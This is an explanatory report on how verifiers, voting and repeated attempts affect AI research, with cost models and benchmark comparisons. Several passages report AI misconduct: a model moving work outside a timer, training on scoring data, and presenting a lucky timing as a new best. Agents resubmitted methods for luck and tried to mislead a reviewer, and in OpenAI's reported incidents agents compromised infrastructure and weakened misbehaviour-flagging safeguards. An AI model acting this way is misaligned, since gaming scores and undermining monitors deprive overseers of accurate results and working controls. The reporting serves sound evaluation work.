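A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. For example, an engineer could read only the attempts accepted by the verifier whose accepted attempts are right 49 per cent of the time, which would mean reading about nine attempts in every hundred. If the engineer approved 90 per cent of the right ones and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, about 90 per cent of the approved attempts would be right.

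Language models make poor second checkers for each other because they tend to be wrong about the same things. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine model judges on 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item. They were all wrong on 51. The standard formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth is

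n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here ρ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and adding judges of the same kind without limit would never bring the total above about 2.6.

The benefit of extra judges also depends on the subject. Iyengar compared a single verdict with the majority of nine, using a pool of eight model judges. On MATH-500 (competition maths problems), the majority accepted slightly more right answers (95.5 per cent, up from 93.1) but also more wrong ones (53.4 per cent, up from 50.7), so the accuracy of the delivered answers barely changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote doesn't correct a mistake that most judges make. On GPQA (graduate-level science questions), the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and accuracy with 64 attempts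 rose by 4.8 points.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested model judges on the work of research agents and found them less accurate at picking the one sound run from a group than at comparing it with one flawed run. Some drop is expected, because the sound run has to outscore every flawed one. A judge's accuracy on pairs, a common way to report quality, therefore overstates how well it would do in best-of-n.

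The most successful attempt to combine weak judges is Weaver, the method Saad-Falcon and colleagues used to narrow the gap between coverage and chosen answers. It starts with 33 open reward models and model judges, turns their scores into yes-or-no votes, and drops the judges that carry little information. It then estimates each remaining judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree with one another and from a few questions with known answers, and gives more weight to the more accurate judges. Finally, it picks the answer most likely to be right given the weighted votes.

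Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question in four sets of maths, science and general-knowledge questions 100 times. The average results were:

| Way of choosing the answer | Share right |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 68.4% |
| Plain average of the ten best-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice (pass@100) | 91.9% |

Weaver closed about four-fifths of the gap between taking the first attempt and choosing perfectly among the attempts, while the plain average closed almost none of it. Running all 33 judges takes far more compute than voting, but a small model trained to imitate their combined verdict kept over 98 per cent of the accuracy and cut the compute for checking by up to 99.97 per cent.

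The method's weakness is that it infers accuracy from agreement. Judges may agree because they recognise right answers, but they may also agree because they share a blind spot. Weaver's statistical model assumes that judges' errors are independent given whether an answer is right, and the panel of nine judges badly violated this assumption. Weaver also did poorly on a set of olympiad problems where very few attempts were right, as is the case for a model that succeeds only occasionally.

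### Voting for the most common answer

With enough attempts, majority voting solves exactly those problems on which the model's most common answer is right, a limit Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 30 per cent of attempts. If it gives one particular wrong answer on 40 per cent, a vote among ten attempts may still be right by luck, but a vote among a thousand almost never will be. If no single wrong answer appears on more than 5 per cent of attempts, a large vote is nearly always right.

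They measured it on the records of the small Llama model from the previous section. The right answer appeared somewhere among 256 attempts for 88 per cent of the problems, but it was picked by the vote for only 45 per cent. The vote's success rate reached that level by about 64 attempts and hardly changed afterwards. It was still much better than the model's 27 per cent on a single attempt. More than half of the vote's successes came on problems that the model usually got wrong, where its wrong answers were too scattered for any one of them to outnumber the right answer.

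Bay and Yearick also describe a correlation ceiling, which is easy to confuse with the modal one. It applies the formula for correlated judges to repeated attempts at the same problem, which tend to succeed or fail together because the problem is easy or hard for all of them. In the records they studied, the correlation was between 0.4 and 0.6, so for estimating a model's average score on a benchmark, 10,000 attempts at each problem gave only about as much information as two independent ones. An evaluator who wants a precise average should add problems instead of attempts. The correlation ceiling does not limit the search for a single success, and neither does the modal ceiling if the verifier is perfect.

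### Checking each step

Verifiers can also check individual steps within a task. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 80 per cent of the time. It gets all ten right only 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10). If a perfect verifier checks every step and the model has up to three tries at each, it gets each step right 99.2 per cent of the time and all ten right 92 per cent of the time.

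Retrying the whole task can reach the same 92 per cent reliability, but it takes up to 23 complete attempts. Even if the lab stops at the first success, the model works through about 86 steps on average, compared with about 12 when every step is checked. A model that seems unable to complete a long task may therefore be close to reliable once a scaffold checks its intermediate work.

However, the step verifier's errors add up. If it wrongly accepts 5 per cent of bad steps and never rejects a good one, the model finishes the task 93 per cent of the time but gets every step right only 82 per cent of the time. In the other 11 per cent of cases, the model finishes but its work contains an error that the verifier accepted.

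Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, pushed the idea to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between three pegs. With 20 discs the solution takes more than a million moves. They asked a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time and sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the leading answer is right with probability

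p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

This turns a 1 per cent error rate into about one in a million, and a 0.1 per cent rate into one in a billion. The system also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning that several samples might share. The system completed the puzzle without an error, whereas a model working alone with a 0.1 per cent error rate would typically go wrong within the first few thousand moves.

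Voting worked here because the right move was nearly always the most common answer, so the modal ceiling did not limit accuracy. The errors were also close to independent, since in two runs over the same 10,000 sampled positions, the model never made a mistake at the same position twice. Conditions in research are less favourable. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the winning strategy in its instructions, so it only had to carry out a plan. Few steps in a research project have one right answer that different attempts would state identically, and a project can fail even when each step is sound. Learned judges are not an easy substitute for voting. *Time to REFLECT* found that model judges had more trouble with the long record of an agent's work than with its final report, and that reading the record cost more.

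### How far can selection be improved?

Studies give conflicting impressions of how much repeated attempts help. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that an imperfect verifier limits what retrying can achieve, however many attempts are made. Bay and Yearick think a few dozen attempts are enough when there is no verifier to certify the answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver kept improving as they raised the number of attempts towards a thousand, while other methods levelled off early.

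Much of the conflict comes from what each group held fixed. Stroebl and colleagues kept the same tests, and Bay and Yearick kept the same voting rule. More attempts can't correct the flaws in either. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a better verifier, which raised the highest accuracy that more attempts could reach. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) provide evidence for this explanation in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*. They reused answers from the Weaver project but had only one reward model or judge at a time choose among them. In the median case, accuracy came within about 3 points of its best value by the tenth attempt.

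A new experiment tested a very weak verifier on 100 science, maths and engineering questions. The verifier scored each answer by the average probability that the model, gpt-6-luna, had assigned to the answer's words. Going from one attempt to 64 raised the share of questions with at least one right answer from 73.6 to 96.0 per cent. Choosing by the verifier raised accuracy only to 76.7 per cent, and majority voting raised it to 78.7 per cent. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the 96.0 per cent reflects lucky guesses, but both methods clearly missed most of the potential gain.

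Their paper is mainly about how to make such curves trustworthy. Someone who measures accuracy for every n from 1 to 64 and picks the best n is selecting on noise, just like someone who picks the fastest of fifty timings. A standard design needs 192,000 answers to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that all 64 values are accurate to within about 3 percentage points. Sarkar and Baichoo needed only 79,133 because they visited every question in every round and compared pairs of fresh runs on the same question. This kept differences in difficulty between questions, which made up about three-quarters of the variance at 64 attempts, from widening the margin of error.

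Results for Weaver on GPQA still conflict. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1 per cent accuracy on the hardest part of GPQA, far above the 47.4 per cent of majority voting. When Iyengar used Weaver's released scores to choose answers on GPQA, accuracy was only about 43 per cent, below the 46 to 49 per cent of a single model judge. The same scores did very well on MATH-500, with accuracy of up to 93 per cent. The two GPQA results involve different selections of questions and different versions of Llama, which may or may not explain the gap of almost 30 points. Until someone explains it, Weaver's average is better evidence of what a combined verifier can achieve than of what it will achieve on a new kind of task.

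Iyengar's method, SPLIT, starts with a small pilot of tasks with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 attempts at each. From the pilot, it estimates how often the model succeeds, how often the verifier errs and how correlated those errors are. It then predicts which division of a fixed budget between attempts and checks will produce the most right answers. On new tasks, the divisions it chose scored within 0.8 points of the best one in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tried lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. For example, when a judge's verdict used as much of the budget as an attempt, getting one verdict per answer was nearly ideal on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA.

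SPLIT ranked the options better than it forecast their performance, and it predicted the results of choosing the highest score less accurately than simple curve-fitting did. It also needs a pilot that resembles the real work and includes enough known answers to show how often the verifier is wrong.

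## Which AI research tasks have a reliable verifier inside a lab?

Making code faster is unusual among AI research tasks because a script can check the result almost immediately. Other tasks take weeks to check, or have no check except another researcher's opinion. The table sorts the main kinds of work by what a lab could use as a verifier. The times are rough estimates.

| Kind of work | What can check it | Time to a verdict | How the check fails |
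|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | Correctness tests and a timer | Seconds to minutes | Lucky timings, work hidden from the timer, bugs the tests miss |
| Lowering training loss at fixed compute | Loss on data kept out of training | Half an hour for a small model, weeks for a large one | Leaked test data, gains that vanish in larger models |
| Diagnosing a fault | Removing the suspected cause and watching for the fault | Minutes for a fault that is easy to trigger, weeks for a rare one | The fault stops for some other reason |
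| Designing an experiment | Running it | As long as the experiment takes | The experiment works but answers the wrong question |
| Interpreting a result | A further experiment that could contradict the explanation | Days or longer | People accept a plausible story and skip the experiment |
| Choosing a research direction | Experts' opinions, and eventually results | Hours for opinions, months or years for results | Experts disagree, and nobody learns how the rejected projects would have gone |

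### Code speed and training loss

Retries work best when the model has access to its own score. RE-Bench tasks usually allow this, so a scaffold can run many short attempts and keep the best. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr reports that METR staff had expected scores to level off as they added attempts, but that this did not happen.

A model can also game a score that it can see. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two kinds of cheating that were new to its research tests. In a test of speeding up training code, the model found a function that ran outside the timed section and moved the real computation there, so the timer measured little more than the lookup of a stored answer. In a forecasting test, the model found the data used for scoring and trained its forecasting model on them. An ordinary correctness test would probably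 have missed the first trick, because moving the computation need not change the program's output.

Anthropic's software checked every run for cheating and technical problems, and the company excluded flagged runs from the scores. People then reviewed every run that set a top score. Reviewing only the winners saves a lot of work under best-of-n, since a person reads one run instead of fifty and moves on to the runner-up if the winner cheated. Winning runs also need review the most because a successful cheat tends to score higher than honest work, though the reviewer still has to recognise tricks that nobody has seen before.

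In a third case, which involved no cheating on the test itself, an Anthropic employee asked Mythos Preview to optimise some code. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code in search of a lucky timing. Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, yet it recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best. That is 1.4 per cent faster than the median and about two standard deviations below it. If a hundred of the runs used the same code and the timings were normally distributed, there would be a 90 per cent chance of at least one result that low without any improvement in the code. The timer worked correctly throughout, and timing the "best" version once more would probably have revealed the error.

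Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its data, takes longer to check because the lab has to train a model each time. Repeated attempts can also overfit the data used for scoring. Bespoke Labs designed the AutoResearchExam benchmark to detect this. Agents spend 24 hours on each of 29 machine-learning tasks, trying to raise a validation score they can see, while the benchmark tracks how quickly they improve on a hidden test.

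A hidden test doesn't help if the lab cares about a different model from the one it tested. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how to get the best performance from a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent over 800 cumulative hours, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A lab can therefore use small-scale scores to choose candidates, but it needs a larger, more expensive run to confirm the best one.

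### Code that passes its tests but nobody would use

Software tests are the most common verifier in a lab. To find out how reliable a pass is, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) from SWE-bench Verified. Five models wrote them, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 2025. The maintainers did not know which changes came from an AI.

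The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR divided the models' merge rates by 68 per cent to allow for this inconsistency. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below test pass rates, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

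Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of every 100 changes pass the tests, and that maintainers would merge 30 of those 60 and reject all the other changes. Then 30 of the 70 changes that maintainers would reject pass the tests, a false acceptance rate of 43 per cent. More attempts would not lower this rate.

How much this matters to a research lab depends on why maintainers rejected the code. Some of it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which a researcher can tolerate in a script for a single experiment. Other changes failed to fix the problem or broke something else. Those faults are worse in research than in ordinary software because a hidden bug in an experiment can produce a false finding.

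METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't produce mergeable work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their changes after review. Better prompting might also have solved many of the problems. The study covered only 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and newer models may do better.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers found a valid solution among the failed changes for only one of the 27 issues they checked.

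Cognition, which makes coding agents, built a benchmark that directly tests whether a maintainer would merge the code. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes 150 tasks, made with more than 20 maintainers and about 40 hours of work per task. A solution passes only if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would require before merging. Version 1.1 is graded with hidden tests and a maintainer's checklist. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the checklist covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, clean builds and style, and the project's conventions. Cognition reports a false positive rate 81 per cent lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another test of software repairs.

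Cognition found that even the best models at the benchmark's launch struggled on it, whereas models have saturated the older SWE-bench. This contrast doesn't cleanly measure how many incorrect solutions the older tests accepted, because Cognition also chose harder tasks.

At 40 hours per task, preparing grading checklists this careful for all 150 tasks takes 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. That is worthwhile for a benchmark that developers will run on every new model, but no lab would spend 40 hours on a checklist for a change that an engineer could write in a day. For one-off work, labs have to rely on existing tests and reviewers.

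Human reviewers are already short of time. Anthropic reports that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If people read every line at the old pace, review would take eight times as long, and comparing several attempts at the same change would add to that.

An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change at Anthropic before it can merge. The company tested the reviewer retrospectively and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Earlier checks had missed all of these bugs, so this is a useful gain, but the reviewer would still have missed most of them. Anthropic's engineers had written that code. The reviewer might catch a smaller share of the bugs in code written by Claude, since language models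 tend to make the same mistakes as one another.

### Finding the cause of a fault

A routine upgrade at Anthropic once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a short description of the problem. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found a debugging flag that triggered the crash, then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect two to three days.

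In this case, the crash was the verifier. If a fault appears whenever the suspected cause is present and disappears whenever that cause is absent, the diagnosis is probably right, and nobody needs to know the answer in advance. A lab could check fifty proposed causes this way if each test took only a few minutes.

Fixes for rare faults are much harder to check. Suppose a fault occurs at random in a large training run, once every ten days on average. If the lab made a change that had no effect, the run would still have a 37 per cent chance of going ten days without a fault. The lab would have to wait 30 days for that chance to fall to 5 per cent. Testing several diagnoses in turn could take longer than the training run. A change can also hide a fault without removing its cause, for example by slowing a program down so that two operations no longer collide.

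Anthropic's internal test CoBench grades diagnoses in an easier way, by comparing them with root causes that people have already found. This is a good way to compare models, but it works only for problems that someone has already solved. If a model proposes fifty causes for an old fault, CoBench can check whether the right one is among them, but an engineer with a new fault has no answer key. A high pass@50 on such a test would therefore lead to useful work only where the engineer could try out the suggestions, as with the crashing jobs.

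Even when a quick check exists, the model may not use it. In an example from Anthropic, an employee asked Mythos Preview whether a placeholder message in some code was necessary. The answer depended on whether the company's interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model first said that it does, then that it doesn't, and confidently explained each answer. When the employee asked for a test, a single request showed that the interface accepts them. A scaffold could require such tests, but Anthropic does not believe that better elicitation would generally fix problems of this kind.

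User satisfaction is a weaker check. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model grades each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly completed the work without needing correction. A session could therefore pass even if the agent's diagnosis was wrong, provided the user believed it.

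### Designing experiments and reading the results

A record of completed runs is poor evidence of good experimental design, because an experiment can run perfectly and still teach the lab nothing. *TasteVal* (2026) tries to isolate skill at choosing experiments by comparing AI systems with 24 human experts under the same limits on compute and time. The experts have the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, to write their code, so differences in coding skill should matter little. They are not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Before starting, each expert spends 4 to 16 hours reading about the field.

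At least two experts attempt each task, and the best attempt becomes the human baseline. The baseline is therefore a best-of-n result with a small n, so comparing it with a single attempt by a model would favour the experts.

Anthropic has tested a smaller decision, choosing the next step in an investigation. It took 129 real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

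Those figures overstate the models' performance, because Anthropic chose moments when the human had made a poor decision. On 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The judge also knew how the researcher's path had turned out, but nobody had tried the model's alternative. A lab that has to choose among fifty suggestions before running any of them would not have that hindsight.

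Models can make basic mistakes when interpreting results. Anthropic describes a session in which Mythos Preview reported that a training run had reached 100 per cent of its target. The user doubted this, and the model then found that it had mistaken the target for the amount completed. The loss was also too high for a finished run. The verifier here was a person who knew roughly what a finished run looks like. When Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about the model, the main weaknesses they reported included verification and research taste (judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing).

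For a less obvious result, the best check is another experiment whose outcome would differ between the competing explanations. One well-chosen experiment can eliminate many of them at once. But generating fifty interpretations saves only the least expensive part of the work, because someone still has to think of the experiment and the lab has to pay for the run.

### Judging research ideas

In one of two August 2026 studies from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, models found better methods than experienced researchers had proposed, but in the other they were much worse than researchers at judging proposals.

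In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again.

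The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measured how much of the distance to a perfect result the training had closed:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A rise from 60 to 80 per cent therefore counted as 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, and it fell to zero if any benchmark failed to improve. This made it hard for an agent to succeed by exploiting one flawed test. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities did not count. The researchers also kept another benchmark hidden from the agents.

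The leading method improved the model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The methods chosen for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in the field spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

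The contest favored the agents because they could learn from every score, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The agents' final figure was also inflated because it was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. It still shows what agents can achieve through repeated attempts when a benchmark can rank them. Human guidance had no measurable benefit in this setting, as 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own.

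A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, much as Mythos Preview had done with its timings. Other agents copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. Only one flagged method, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

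In the second study, models judged ideas without testing them. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers were confident. Even on these clear cases, Baig, Joren and Benton estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice only 77 per cent of the time.

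The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and almost all the others were within two standard deviations of chance. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models. Even so, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of agents, which suggests that general ability carries over poorly.

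A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More effort might change both numbers. The *TASTE* labels also record researchers' preferences, and a project they liked could still fail. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a larger test of the same general skill in *SoundnessBench*. They reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from conference submissions and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. Those labels are also opinions, but the reviewers had a full paper to judge.

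The two August results are compatible because the agents in the first study did not need to predict which idea would work. They could test each one with half an hour of training, so one chip could test 48 ideas a day. If each test took a week, the same chip could test only 52 ideas a year, and the lab would have to choose them carefully.

A judge at the level of these models would help little with that choice. In a three-round knockout contest among eight proposals, a judge with a 60 per cent chance of being right in each round would pick the best proposal 22 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for a random choice. A judge with a 77 per cent chance would pick it 46 per cent of the time. Real proposals are often closer in quality than the pairs in the test, which would lower both judges' results.

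Researchers disagree about how much of AI research depends on such choices. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that evaluations on narrow, easily verified tasks reveal little about open-ended ones. Anthropic answers this sort of objection by arguing that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, models with poor research taste could still speed up the field while people set the direction.

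The work on the ten behaviours supports Anthropic's view for problems that someone has already turned into a good set of measurements. Creating those measurements is also research, but no equally quick verifier exists for it. Chen and colleagues note that an agent has nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Other failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so testing a single fix could require many long runs.

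## What do retries cost compared with a human researcher?

Even where a lab has a good verifier, retrying makes sense only if it costs less than having a person do the task. Each attempt uses time, tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and often chips for running experiments, and someone or something has to check the result. Some attempts also do damage, either while they run or later, when the lab relies on a bad result that the verifier accepted.

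Attempts that only write and test short programs are easy to run in parallel, but attempts that train models are limited by how many chips are available. If each attempt needs six chips for two hours, running fifty at once takes 300 chips, while running them one after another on the same six chips takes 100 hours.

A lab that cuts back on one kind of experiment usually finds another use for the chips. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 7 August, early evidence that the company's new model Astra might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to confine it to more secure research environments. The following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. The cost of a retry is therefore the value of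 whatever else the lab would have run on those chips. That may be very little overnight, when chips are idle, and more than the chips' listed price when several teams are waiting for them.

Running attempts in parallel saves time but uses more attempts. Suppose a model succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts, each attempt takes two hours, and an automatic verifier instantly accepts 90 per cent of the successful ones. A lab that makes one attempt at a time and stops at the first success the verifier accepts needs 22 attempts and 44 hours on average. If it starts 65 attempts at once, it has a 95 per cent chance of an accepted success within two hours, but it pays for three times as many attempts. Batches of twenty are a reasonable compromise, averaging about 33 attempts and a little over three hours.

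Human checking is much harder to speed up. If a reviewer needs an hour to check each result, the 65 that arrive after two hours will take more than a week and a half of full-time work.

### Working out the cost per verified success

Suppose a lab makes N attempts, each of which costs c to run and v to check. Of these, Np are right, and a verifier with sensitivity s accepts Nps of them. The other N(1 − p) are wrong, and a verifier with false acceptance rate f accepts N(1 − p)f of those. If each wrong acceptance does harm worth h, the lab's total cost is N(c + v) + N(1 − p)fh. Dividing by the Nps real successes gives

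cost per verified success = (c + v) / (ps) + h(1 − p)f / (ps)

The first term is the cost of running and checking attempts until the verifier accepts a correct one. The second is the harm from the wrong ones it accepts before then. The formula assumes that the lab eventually notices each wrong acceptance, pays h to fix it and resumes searching.

Suppose an attempt costs $20, the verifier accepts 90 per cent of correct attempts and 1 per cent of wrong ones, and each wrong acceptance costs $500 to fix. A person could do the task for $1,200, a day's work at $150 an hour. The table gives the cost per verified success with an automatic check and with a human one. Both checks have the same error rates in this example, so only their price differs.

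| Success rate of one attempt | Automatic check at $5 | Human check at $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $660 | $2,770 |
| 1% | $3,330 | $13,900 |

Only the $660 case costs less than the person. The $2,770 and $3,330 cases are within five times the person's cost, a multiple that appears in Anthropic's safety framework, and the $13,900 case is nearly twelve times the person's cost.

The cost of checking matters about as much as the model's success rate. With the automatic check, retries cost less than the human researcher if the model succeeds on more than about 2.8 per cent of attempts, and no more than five times as much if it succeeds on at least about 0.6 per cent. With the human check, the model would need success rates of 11.5 and 2.3 per cent to meet the same limits.

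A lab can avoid most of the cost of human checking by having the engineer read only what the automatic check has accepted. At a success rate of 5 per cent, the engineer reads about 1.2 candidates for each real success. If the engineer makes no mistakes, no bad result gets through and each success costs about $680, barely more than with the automatic check alone. At a success rate of 1 per cent, each success costs about $2,990, which is less than with the automatic check alone because the harm the engineer prevents would cost more than the reading.

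The formula leaves out the cost of building the verifier. If an engineer spends $1,000 worth of time building a test before the first attempt, a task that would otherwise cost $660 costs $1,660, and the lab should give it to a person. If the same test serves ten similar tasks, it adds only $100 to each. Retries are therefore cheapest for work that a lab does repeatedly, such as speeding up training code. The comparison also slightly understates the cost of using a person, since people fail at some tasks and their work needs checking too.

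### When an attempt does damage

A wrong acceptance can cost far more than $500. If a faulty result went into a large training run and cost $50,000 to fix, the total in the $660 case would rise to about $11,100, nearly all of it from that harm. It would then be worth paying for a more careful check, since a $100 check that wrongly accepted only 0.1 per cent of bad attempts would bring the total down to about $3,700.

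The harm from a mistake is hard to estimate in advance because other work may build on it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day. That error came to light within a day, but a wrong result in a lab's training methods could influence many later experiments before anyone noticed.

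An attempt can also do damage when the verifier correctly rejects its result, because rejecting code does not undo what the agent did while writing it. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 causes a $1 million accident. This adds $100 to the expected cost of every attempt. At a success rate of 5 per cent, it adds about $2,200 to the cost of each verified success in the invented case, more than three times the original $660.

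Each retry is another opportunity for such an accident. A lab that makes one attempt at each of 200 tasks has a 2 per cent chance of at least one accident. If it makes 50 attempts at each task, the chance is 63 per cent.

OpenAI's experience gives some idea of how much an accident can disrupt research. On 20 July 2026, the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that hosted its training environments, then restored it with many more restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new rules. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI does not connect the incident with retries.

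Damage can also make later attempts less trustworthy. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging bad behaviour by AI. If an agent weakens a check that a lab uses to screen attempts, the false acceptance rate rises for every later attempt, and the formula needs a higher value of f.

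A lab can lower these risks by isolating each attempt, with no internet access and no permission to change shared systems. Isolation works well for tasks like working on the code that trains a small network, where everything the agent needs fits on one machine. It is less practical for finding a fault in a computing cluster, because the agent has to work on the cluster itself.

### People and agents on the same research tasks

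The best-known comparison of repeated AI attempts with human work is RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. Wijk, Lin and colleagues, in *RE-Bench*, collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts in machine learning. There are seven tasks:

- speeding up a script that fine-tunes a language model
- writing a fast kernel
- repairing a model whose embeddings (the numbers that represent words inside it) are damaged
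- predicting good settings for a large training run from small experiments
- building a language model without some of the usual mathematical operations
- training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to answer questions
- writing a scaffold that helps a model solve programming problems in the language Rust

Experts and agents worked under the same conditions, each with a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 chips, and a way to score their progress. In eight hours, 82 per cent of the experts' attempts scored above zero, and 24 per cent matched or beat a strong reference solution that METR had prepared.

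An agent did not have to spend its time on a single run. Eight hours is enough for sixteen half-hour attempts or four two-hour attempts, and Wijk and colleagues counted the best result, using score@k. They treated people in the same way for budgets longer than eight hours, so a human budget of 32 hours meant the best of four attempts by different experts. These were the results for the models of 2024:

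| Total time per task | Best agents compared with experts |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Agents scored four times as high |
| 8 hours | Experts scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours | Experts scored twice as high |

The agents' early lead came partly from speed, since they submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of those solutions scored close to zero, but a few were excellent. On the kernel task, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a different solution that beat those of all nine experts who tried the task. Best-of-k works well with results like these because poor attempts don't lower the agent's score.

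The experts gained more from additional time than the AI models did. Someone who has spent two hours reading the code can use the next six hours of the same attempt to improve it. Separate attempts by four experts also probably bring more varied ideas than sixty-four short runs of one model.

Visible scores favour best-of-k because the agent can submit its highest-scoring solution. In the cost formula, a visible score reduces v to almost nothing. It also keeps f low, as long as the measurement is not too noisy and the agent doesn't cheat. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that real research engineering is larger in scope than their tasks, with less clear goals and slower feedback, so an agent would seldom get such a cheap and accurate score there.

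However, comparing people and agents by the hour makes the agents look expensive. Wijk and colleagues note that an agent's tokens cost very little next to human labour. Suppose, using invented prices, that an expert costs $1,200 for eight hours and an agent's tokens for the same time cost $20. Both also use six chips at $3 an hour each, which adds $144. The expert's attempt then costs $1,344 and the agent's $164, so the same money pays for about eight agent attempts. Counting only wages and tokens would suggest sixty, but the agent's cost advantage shrinks when both need the same expensive chips.

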